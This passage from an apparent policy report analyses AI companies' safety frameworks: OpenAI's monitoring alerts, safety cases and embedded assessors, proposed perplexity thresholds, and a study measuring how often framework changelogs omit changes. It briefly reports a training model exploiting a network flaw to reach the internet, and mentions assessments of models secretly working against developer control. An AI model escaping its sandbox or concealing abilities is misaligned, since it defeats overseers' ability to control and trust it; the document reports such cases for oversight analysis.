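According to the same post, when the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has thus written a "cannot rule out" rule with a deadline for a single suspicious action, but no such rule for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

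On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply without anyone first deciding what the model can do, whereas Google's framework requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

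OpenAI had a recent reason to want checks during training. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

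In November OpenAI described a three-stage process. A model starts in research, where the company trains it in sealed environments without live internet access. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. By then the company also said it had introduced safety cases.

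In 2025, OpenAI tied its tests mainly to deployment, leaving a gap that reviews between stages would partly close. How well those reviews work depends on who can stop a model from advancing. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that rules on thresholds. The word "may" leaves open whether a research team could pass its own model to the next stage without the group seeing it.

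As of early December 2026, the newest Preparedness Framework that a search found was the April 2025 version. OpenAI had kept part of its August promise by strengthening its safeguards and describing them publicly, but it had apparently not published the document meant to bring them together. Its newest commitments are therefore spread across a series of posts. OpenAI can change a practice described in a post without issuing a new edition of the framework, so someone comparing editions would not see the change.

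### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI also began to let outsiders examine some of this work. In September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements describe the work.

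| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
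| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

None of these assignments, as described, is to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The assessors may well find evidence relevant to that question, and a model that hides its abilities would undermine any classification. But OpenAI still decides alone whether to treat its next model as High or Critical.

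In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It needs that right because the terms, which TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, restrict what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they often cannot tell from a redacted report, but not how serious it was.

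Critics mostly objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, adds that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

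OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of a first pilot, though it does not explain why Altman promised more. TheZvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, but concludes that it does not satisfy Altman's pledge.

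ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the programme began. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### A proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds that would bind the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models crossed each limit. The limits could move as safeguards and people's own abilities improve. The plan builds on an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

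OpenAI's main argument is that common thresholds would keep a cautious company from falling behind its competitors. It had paused training in September, to its own disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common thresholds address the weakness of competitor clauses, which let each company relax its safeguards because another has done so. OpenAI had earlier called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

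The first threshold would require a developer to show that it can still monitor its models reliably, because OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI suggests defining a model's capability using a measure called perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position *i*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options at each step. Better models have lower perplexity, so OpenAI would raise a perplexity threshold by lowering the number.

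The measure does not depend on a panel's opinion about what counts as "significant" help, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models, so they can forecast it before a training run ends. But the results are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges in remarks that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays from TechCrunch. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. If the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 150, their perplexities are 2³, or 8, and 2², or 4. The second looks far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had been trained on.

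Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss these gains, as did the computing-power trigger that OpenAI dropped in 2025. Perplexity also does not compare a model with people, which OpenAI wants the limits to do.

OpenAI gives no value for any threshold and no test that a developer must pass to show it can monitor its model. It does not say who would judge the result or enforce the limit, and InfoCom notes that the role of governments also remains open. OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models over time to help establish a common measure, but other companies cannot verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code.

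## December 2025 to September 2026: measuring what developers leave out of their change notes

When a company revises its safety framework, most readers learn what changed from its revision account, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline. The revisions described so far suggest that these accounts leave a lot out, but they can't show how common omissions are, because anyone who looks for omissions will find some. Measuring that requires listing every change, including those the company reported, and checking each against the account. Zhu published such a study in September 2026, after two earlier projects had covered parts of the problem.

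### Scores and logs

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated how fully each framework addressed each criterion, from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting their peers' provisions.

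These scores are a poor guide to where a company has set its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining thresholds even if those thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model before release. If the company then raised a threshold and defined the new one just as clearly, its score would stay the same. Total scores can also hide changes. If a company drops a promise and loses 25 points on one criterion, but gains 25 on another of equal weight, its total stays the same.

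xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions. xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google had promised to update its safety cases and now only "may" do so. It had also stopped naming the three internal councils responsible for reviews.

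They also describe a change at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final version without them. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a reader comparing only scores would have had no reason to ask whether it did.

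The comparisons cover selected passages from two companies. Stelling and colleagues did not count all the changes or calculate what share the companies had disclosed. Their scores also go out of date with each revision. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps an online log, Watchtower, of edits to AI companies' policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes some of the entries in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI adopted its 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

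Another entry concerns Google's rule that a model needs new safety tests if it gains meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the group that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had also run additional tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

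Neither company edited its framework in these cases, so comparing versions would not have revealed them. The group also catches edits to other documents. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the group noticed Anthropic had deleted several promises made with the Biden administration in 2023, apparently without announcing it.

But readers can't tell from a log of this kind how typical its entries are. If it contained 20 unannounced edits, they might be 20 of 25 edits or 20 of 2,000. The group is also looking for failures, so it has little reason to record a change that a company explained well.

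### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave him 19 pairs of consecutive versions. He traced twelve of these pairs, covering 710 commitments. Eight of the traced pairs have a revision account, and the other four, all xAI's, do not. The pairs he left out include all five that Anthropic published with a redline.

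He counted a sentence as a commitment if the developer bound itself to a practice, whether with a strong word such as "must" or a weak one such as "may". He treated descriptions such as "we test every model" like "must", because companies often write their policies this way. He then looked for each commitment in the newer version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document, and he also recorded new commitments.

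A change is material if it affects at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it discloses, or what happens as a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength does not count. If a company promises tests "including" tests for hacking and later drops hacking from the list, the change is material. The same deletion is normally not material if the company introduced the list with "for example".

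For each material change, Zhu asked what somebody who had read only the company's revision account would know about it:

- The change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is enough for the company to describe the right group of commitments and say which way they moved.
- It is partly announced if the company mentions the commitment or its group without giving the direction or substance of the change.
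- It is silent if the company published an account that does not identify the change even in this general way.

Let *A*, *P* and *S* be the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes in a revision, and let *M* be their total. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

For example, Zhu traced 41 commitments from OpenAI's 2023 Beta to version 2, the 2025 revision, and found 42 material changes, ten of them additions. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, including its competitor clause, and partly announced 14. It did not announce the other ten, such as the footnote exempting models derived from one below the High threshold. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as omissions, is therefore (10 + 14)/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 10/42, or 24%.

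| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
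| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

### Two thirds or a third

Across the eight revisions, the strict rate is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%). The difference is the partly announced changes, about a third of the total, so the size of the problem depends on whether those count as left out.

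Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework. It didn't say that reviews would become less frequent, but an interested reader would at least know where to look. Google wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it made its AI research threshold vaguer, which could leave a reader worse informed than if it had said nothing. The strict rate counts both changes against the companies, which is too harsh on Microsoft, and the lenient rate counts neither, which is too generous to Google.

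Zhu counts some changes as announced even though the developer described them only in general terms. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic explained that it was replacing commitments it could not keep on its own with more realistic ones. Zhu counts this as announcing that Anthropic no longer promises to delete a model's weights if it cannot secure them. Someone who read only the post would have known that Anthropic had loosened its commitments, but probably not that it had dropped this promise.

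The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company changes three commitments in a section and announces only one, counting by commitment gives two silent changes. Counting by section gives none, because one announcement is enough for the whole section. This second method lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Neither method is wrong, because readers need different levels of detail. A biosecurity researcher who relies on one promise needs to know whether that promise changed, while a journalist may only need to know which parts of the framework to reread.

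Two choices about what to include affect the rates less than one might expect. Anthropic's two revisions and Meta's account for 246 of the 392 changes, but weighting each revision equally gives average rates of 66% and 31%. Additions account for 151 of the changes, and a company might reasonably see less need to list every new promise. Excluding additions, the rates are 66% and 32%.

Leaving out xAI makes a larger difference. Zhu gives xAI no rate because it published no revision accounts, so its 88 material changes are missing from the totals. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%, which means a company can lower the industry's measured rate by publishing no revision accounts.

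It is unclear whether 64% is unusually bad, because nobody appears to have measured how completely, for example, drug companies or airlines report changes to their own safety procedures. The rates also give every change equal weight. In 2024, Anthropic left the removal of its general promise to pause out of its change log, and this counts the same as leaving out an edit to a minor procedure.

### Language models checking language models

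Deciding whether a company has announced a change often takes judgement, so the results depend on who does the coding. A Claude model coded the rows first, using Zhu's written rules, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually. To test the results, he had the same model code everything again three times. He re-examined all 249 rows where any of those runs differed from his answers, and had new copies of the model code those rows without seeing his answers.

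These checks lowered the lenient rate, which estimates the share of changes that companies omit altogether, from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved about 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate also counts partly announced changes as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The main claim, that companies fail to identify most changes clearly, was therefore fairly stable.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu measures their agreement with his codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions.

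Most of this disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced. The models' labels matched Zhu's 94% of the time on whether a change was completely silent, which supports the final lenient rate over the earlier one. Their labels gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% from his. A different coder would probably shift the strict rate by several percentage points but not bring it near zero.

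Zhu acknowledges that he was the only human who coded the rows. He also wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and he knew what he expected to find. The models that checked his work are all from one family and may miss the same errors. Anthropic, which develops them, is also one of the companies studied, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured Anthropic, but a test with human coders would be more convincing. Zhu released the coding instructions and sample so that others can run one.

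### Whether companies hide the bad news

Zhu's most serious finding is that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. With those included, weakenings make up 230 of 480 material changes, or 48%. Most additions presumably create new duties, though some may be worded no more strongly than "may". The 75% figure is a better guide to what happens to existing promises, which companies usually weaken when they change them.

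Some coding rules push the 75% upwards. The 54 commitments that moved in both directions count as weakened. If they all counted as strengthened, the share would fall to about 58%. Zhu also treats a loss of precision as a weakening, including in Google's AI research threshold, although the vaguer wording could make it trigger either earlier or later.

The claim that companies are quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings is based only on the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) are silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), an odds ratio of 2.12 (*p* = 0.022). Under the lenient reading, the rates are 33% and 30%, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.15, *p* = 0.74).

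| How the company reported the change | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |
| Total | 187 | 54 |

Companies omit changes that weaken their policies about as often as changes that strengthen them. But when they do mention a change, they are more likely to describe it clearly if it strengthens the policy. This is still a reason to distrust change notes, because a reader who sees that testing rules have been "refined" may assume they have improved.

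The evidence for it is less solid than one would expect from a *p*-value of 0.022. The whole difference depends on the line between announced and partly announced, the distinction on which the coders disagreed most. One coding rule also contributes to the difference. If a company writes that it strengthened a group of safeguards but it loosened some of them, the strengthenings count as announced and the weakenings as only partly announced. The rule is fair, because such a description would mislead readers, but it means that a company can produce the difference just by describing its revision in positive terms.

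The test also treats the changes as independent, although many come from the same document and the same author. A cruder check is to count revisions. In seven of the eight, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided would happen about 7% of the time. Some of the seven are very weak evidence, because OpenAI's has only two strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the silent shares are 77% for weakenings and 75% for strengthenings.

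Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which describes how specialisation can stop anyone from seeing the combined effect of many small departures from the rules. People who write a changelog may likewise report the changes they set out to make and not notice the others. This would produce omissions, but it would not make unfavourable changes more likely to be omitted than others. The second explanation is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure and say less about how they depart from it, which would make weakenings harder to see.

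Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the difference in direction better. But on the lenient reading there is hardly any difference to explain, and the first explanation is enough. He does not claim that companies intend to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be keen to promote the new provisions. His data come only from published text, so he cannot tell an oversight from a deliberate omission.

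### Changes to thresholds

Zhu also gives separate figures for commitments about triggers and thresholds, a category that covers definitions of dangerous abilities and rules on when tests must run. Of the 60 material changes in this category that have a revision account, 60% are silent on the strict reading and 18% on the lenient one. The lenient rate is the lowest of his nine categories, though he does not test whether the differences between categories are real.

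Companies omitted about 11 of the 60 changes entirely, partly announced about 25 and clearly announced about 24. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 contains a typical partly announced change. The company announced that Risk Reports would appear every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped the rule requiring tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

Companies were somewhat worse at reporting changes to what they disclose, with a strict rate of 69% and a lenient rate of 29%. For changes to what a company must do after a test result, the rates are 53% and 28%. These categories matter as much as the thresholds, since a company can leave a threshold alone and remove the duty to tell anyone when a model reaches it. Each category's rates are based on about 40 to 60 changes, so differences of about ten points between them mean little.

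### Lists, essays and redlines

Eight revisions are too few to show whether itemised changelogs or narrative accounts, such as blog posts, are more complete. The strict rate is 61% for the five revisions with itemised accounts and 70% for the three with narrative ones. Zhu tested whether chance could explain this gap by recalculating it for all 56 ways of choosing three of the eight revisions as the "narrative" ones. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13% of them.

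Length does not seem to help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%. Google's account of version 3.1 has 358 words in six items and a rate of 48%, the lowest of the eight. Zhu finds that the rate tends to fall as the number of separate items rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But that falls short of the usual 5% test, which with eight revisions requires a correlation of about 0.74 in size. Microsoft used six items, as Google did, and had the highest rate, 86%. When Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation shrinks to −0.13.

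The evidence for redlines is clearer, partly because a redline shows every edit, so the rate for a revision that has one is zero by definition. Zhu checked this on one revision, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, and the redline marked all five material changes he found. A reader who had only Anthropic's two written summaries would have learned just the general subject of one change and completely missed another, which altered the comparison that decides whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model.

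Anthropic published a redline but never told readers which direction those two changes went in. Of the 15 passages marked in the redline, six were editorial, such as a new date, and readers had to work out what the other nine meant. That is manageable for five changes, but would take much longer for a revision like version 3.0, which had 86 changes and no redline.

### Files replaced without a new version number

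All of these comparisons depend on each new text having a new label. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version label. Most of the replacements were harmless. Google corrected the spelling of a contributor's name, OpenAI changed some punctuation, and Microsoft fixed text that had displayed badly.

On 28 March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file, also labelled version 1.1, and published no account of the differences. Zhu judges two of the changes material. The original file covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Meta deleted the words "match or", so a model that only equalled the best no longer fell under the framework. Meta also replaced the reference to a "catastrophic outcome" in its condition for withholding a model with a reference to a "threat scenario".

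The first edit loosened the framework by making it cover fewer models. It is harder to judge whether the second did too. In Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues reproduce it, a catastrophic outcome is a type of harm, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, and a threat scenario describes how that harm could happen. Tying the condition to the scenarios makes it more specific, but it might then not cover a model that helps cause the same outcome by a route Meta had not described.

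Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could therefore have had frameworks with different scopes without knowing it. Zhu could compare the two files because the Internet Archive had kept copies of both. The silent revision rate excludes these replacements because it covers only changes between versions with different labels. Two material cases would hardly alter a total of 392, but they show that a version number is not enough to identify what a company has promised.

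### A duty to list every change

Zhu argues that current laws require the wrong thing. California requires companies to justify a change and the EU code requires them to describe it, but a general explanation can satisfy both requirements, and that is what most of the accounts in his study provide. He proposes also requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

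He finds no sign that the existing duties have made accounts more complete. The strict rate is 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. He notes that eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction. The two groups also contain different companies, and a law that requires developers to give reasons for changes would not necessarily lead them to list more changes.

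A full list would be most useful to people who do not follow every revision. An auditor who checks a company against its current framework takes every earlier silent change as given, but with a list could see which promises the company used to make. The EU's AI Office is better placed than most readers because it receives each update from the companies that signed the code and could calculate the silent revision rate itself.

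A list of changes would not address all of Gallagher's criticisms of the laws. She argues that the laws set few minimum standards, provide no independent check on whether companies follow their frameworks, and do nothing to stop companies from weakening them. A company that listed every change accurately could still weaken all of its commitments. She points to financial auditing, where a separate board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that companies must follow. Listing changes is a much smaller reform, but it would be easier to adopt because it does not require agreement on the right thresholds.

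Zhu also warns that a developer might comply with the duty in form only, by publishing a redline that marks every edit and leaves readers to find the important ones. Elsewhere in the study he writes that a redline satisfies the duty "mechanically", but that cannot be right if the list has to state the direction of each change, since his own check found two changes for which Anthropic gave no direction. A redline would be a good appendix to the list but could not replace it.

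The developer would presumably also decide which changes are material and how to describe them. It could list nine trivial changes and leave out the one that matters, and its silent revision rate would be only 10%. It could also combine several edits into one entry, or describe a commitment that became both stronger and weaker as stronger. Some changes are hard to label honestly. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its novel weapons threshold, for example, lowered the harm required and raised the help required in the same edit. If a rule made companies print the old and new wording beside each entry, as Meta did when it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", readers could judge for themselves whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. The rule would also have to apply whenever a company replaces the file, or a developer could avoid it by keeping the old version number.

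## What a changed threshold tells an outsider

A company's reason for changing a threshold affects what outsiders should expect next, but even a complete list of changes would not show that reason. A company may never need to raise its weapons threshold again if it did so because research showed that the attack it feared is impractical. If it did so because its next model was about to cross the threshold, it may raise it again when a later model gets close. Outsiders rarely see the discussions behind a revision, so they have to infer the reason from the wording, the timing and what the company does afterwards.

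### Six explanations for a revision

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same revision.

| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of the threat | A specific finding, and changes that go in both directions | No finding, and every change happens to let the newest model pass |
| Tests that no longer discriminate | Recent models near the top score, and old protections still in place while the company looks for better tests | Tests that still separate stronger models from weaker ones |
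| A model about to cross | A narrow change to the level the model is near, after internal tests and before release | A model that falls on the same side of both wordings |
| Competition | Looser duties soon after a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | Rivals with equal or stronger safeguards |
| Cost | Cheaper duties, with the capability level left alone | New duties that cost as much as the old ones |
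| Legal alignment | Terms and intervals that match a law, near the date it takes effect | Changes that no law asks for |

Microsoft's switch to yearly reviews is consistent with an effort to match the law, since the EU code also uses a twelve-month interval. But the code allows more frequent reviews, so it doesn't fully explain why Microsoft gave up its stricter schedule. Saving staff time might. Saving resources would also explain why Anthropic, in May 2025, excluded insiders from the thieves its security must stop. That change left every capability threshold as it was, but removed some of the thieves who are hardest to stop.

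The two hardest explanations to tell apart are that a company's tests were failing and that a model was about to cross the threshold, because both lead to a revision at about the same time. As models approach a dangerous ability, they tend to reach the top scores on tests for it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its lower research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Either explanation fits those dates. How a company responds to doubts about its tests is better evidence than the timing, because a company that isn't trying to escape a duty can keep the old protections while it develops new tests. Anthropic partly did this by continuing its sabotage reports.

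A company's stated reason is useful only if the company would have been less likely to give it had some other explanation been true. Anthropic said that both its May 2026 change to the novel weapons threshold and its July change to the automated research threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". A company with any of the six motives could write that. Anthropic's reason for its April revision is more informative. The company wrote that readers had pointed out unclear language in the research threshold, and anyone can confirm that the February wording had two possible meanings.

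### When a lower threshold costs something

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could identify productive applicants when every applicant claims to be productive. He showed that employers can use a degree to tell applicants apart, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get. If *B* is the value of being believed, a signal works when an honest sender has to give up less than *B* to send it and an impostor would have to give up more than *B*.

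Suppose two developers, Acme and Bolt, each have a threshold of 50 on a hacking test and are considering lowering it to 40. Acme expects its next model to score 30, and Bolt expects 45. Lowering the threshold would earn each developer public trust worth $10 million. It would also cost each $1 million for extra tests, and Bolt would have to spend another $20 million on the safeguards its model would then need. Acme therefore lowers its threshold and Bolt does not. These figures are invented, but a reader who knew the dollar amounts could infer from Acme's decision that its next model will probably score below 40.

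That is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show that Acme would spend a lot on safety, because Acme hasn't had to. Readers can't tell whether it would until a model crosses the lower threshold and the company pays for the safeguards. They also need a way to check the score. Otherwise Bolt could lower its threshold to 40, report a score of 38 that no one could verify, and gain readers' trust while paying only for the tests.

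Gemini 3.7 Flash reached neither of Google's new tracked levels, so Google has paid for the testing but has not visibly had to add safeguards because of them. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that thresholds affect what a developer does, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them, and users could notice when the filters blocked an answer. OpenAI's pauses in its work on Astra were presumably expensive too, but outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of them.

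Raising a threshold saves a company money only if one of its models falls between the old level and the new one. If the company's best model is below both, it gains nothing immediately, though it may have raised the threshold with a later model in mind.

### Whether silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why readers might treat silence as bad news. Suppose five companies revise their frameworks, and the effects on safety are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. Each company knows its own effect and can prove it without expense or effort. If nobody publishes, readers assume each company is at the average, 0, so the companies at +2 and +1 gain by publishing. The other three average −1, so the company at 0 publishes too. The last two average −1.5, so the company at −1 publishes, and readers can conclude that the silent company is at −2.

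This reasoning would have misled readers about xAI's December 2025 revision, because it implies that they should assume the worst when a company publishes no account of its changes. Zhu found no account of the revision, but it mostly made xAI's framework stricter. He counted one weaker commitment, three stronger ones and five new ones.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that the chain of reasoning breaks down when readers are unsure whether a company has the information at all. Suppose each of the five companies has a 40% chance of not knowing the overall effect of its own revision. Some silent companies then have nothing to hide, and the company at −1 can stay silent among them. Readers should now expect a silent company's effect to be

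(0.6 × (−1 − 2)/5) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/5) ≈ −0.56

instead of −2. The company at 0 still publishes if it knows its effect, because 0 is better than −0.56.

How well ignorance excuses a company's silence depends on what the company is silent about. Any company can take a few minutes to produce a redline showing the changes to its own framework, so ignorance is a poor explanation for a missing one. There may be other innocent reasons, since a redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, would be very hard to read. Ignorance is a better excuse for silence about an unreleased model, because outsiders don't know whether the company has finished testing it.

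Grossman and Milgrom also assume that readers notice when a company stays silent and that companies can prove what they publish. Few people compare versions of a safety framework, and a company that calls its definitions "sharpened" has not proved anything. A company can therefore often stay silent, or describe a change vaguely, without anyone thinking worse of it.

### Revisions and release dates

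If a company changes a threshold to let a particular model through, it will probably do so between testing the model and releasing it. The table compares every dated revision in Zhu's collection with the developer's next major release, and also includes the file that Meta replaced without a new version number. It gives a range or a maximum where the date of the next release is uncertain.

| Date | Revision | Main direction | Next major release | Days until release |
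|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Mostly looser | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | No count | Gemini 2.0 Pro, experimental | 1 |
| 20 February 2025 | xAI, second draft | One change, looser | Grok 4 | 139 |
| 28 March 2025 | Meta 1.1, replaced file | Looser | Llama 4 | 8 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Mixed | Claude Opus 4 | 52 |
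| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Mostly looser | o3 and o4-mini | 1 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Looser | Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Mixed | Grok Code Fast 1 | About 7 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Mixed | Gemini 3 Pro | 57 |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Mostly tighter | Grok 4.20 | 121 at most |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Looser on reviews | Unknown | Unknown |
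| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Mostly looser | Claude Mythos Preview | 36 to 65 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Unclear | Claude Mythos Preview | 28 at most |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta 2 | Mixed, with many additions | Muse Spark | 1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Mostly tighter | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 to 44 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Tighter on outside review | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 41 at most |
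| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Unclear | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 14 |
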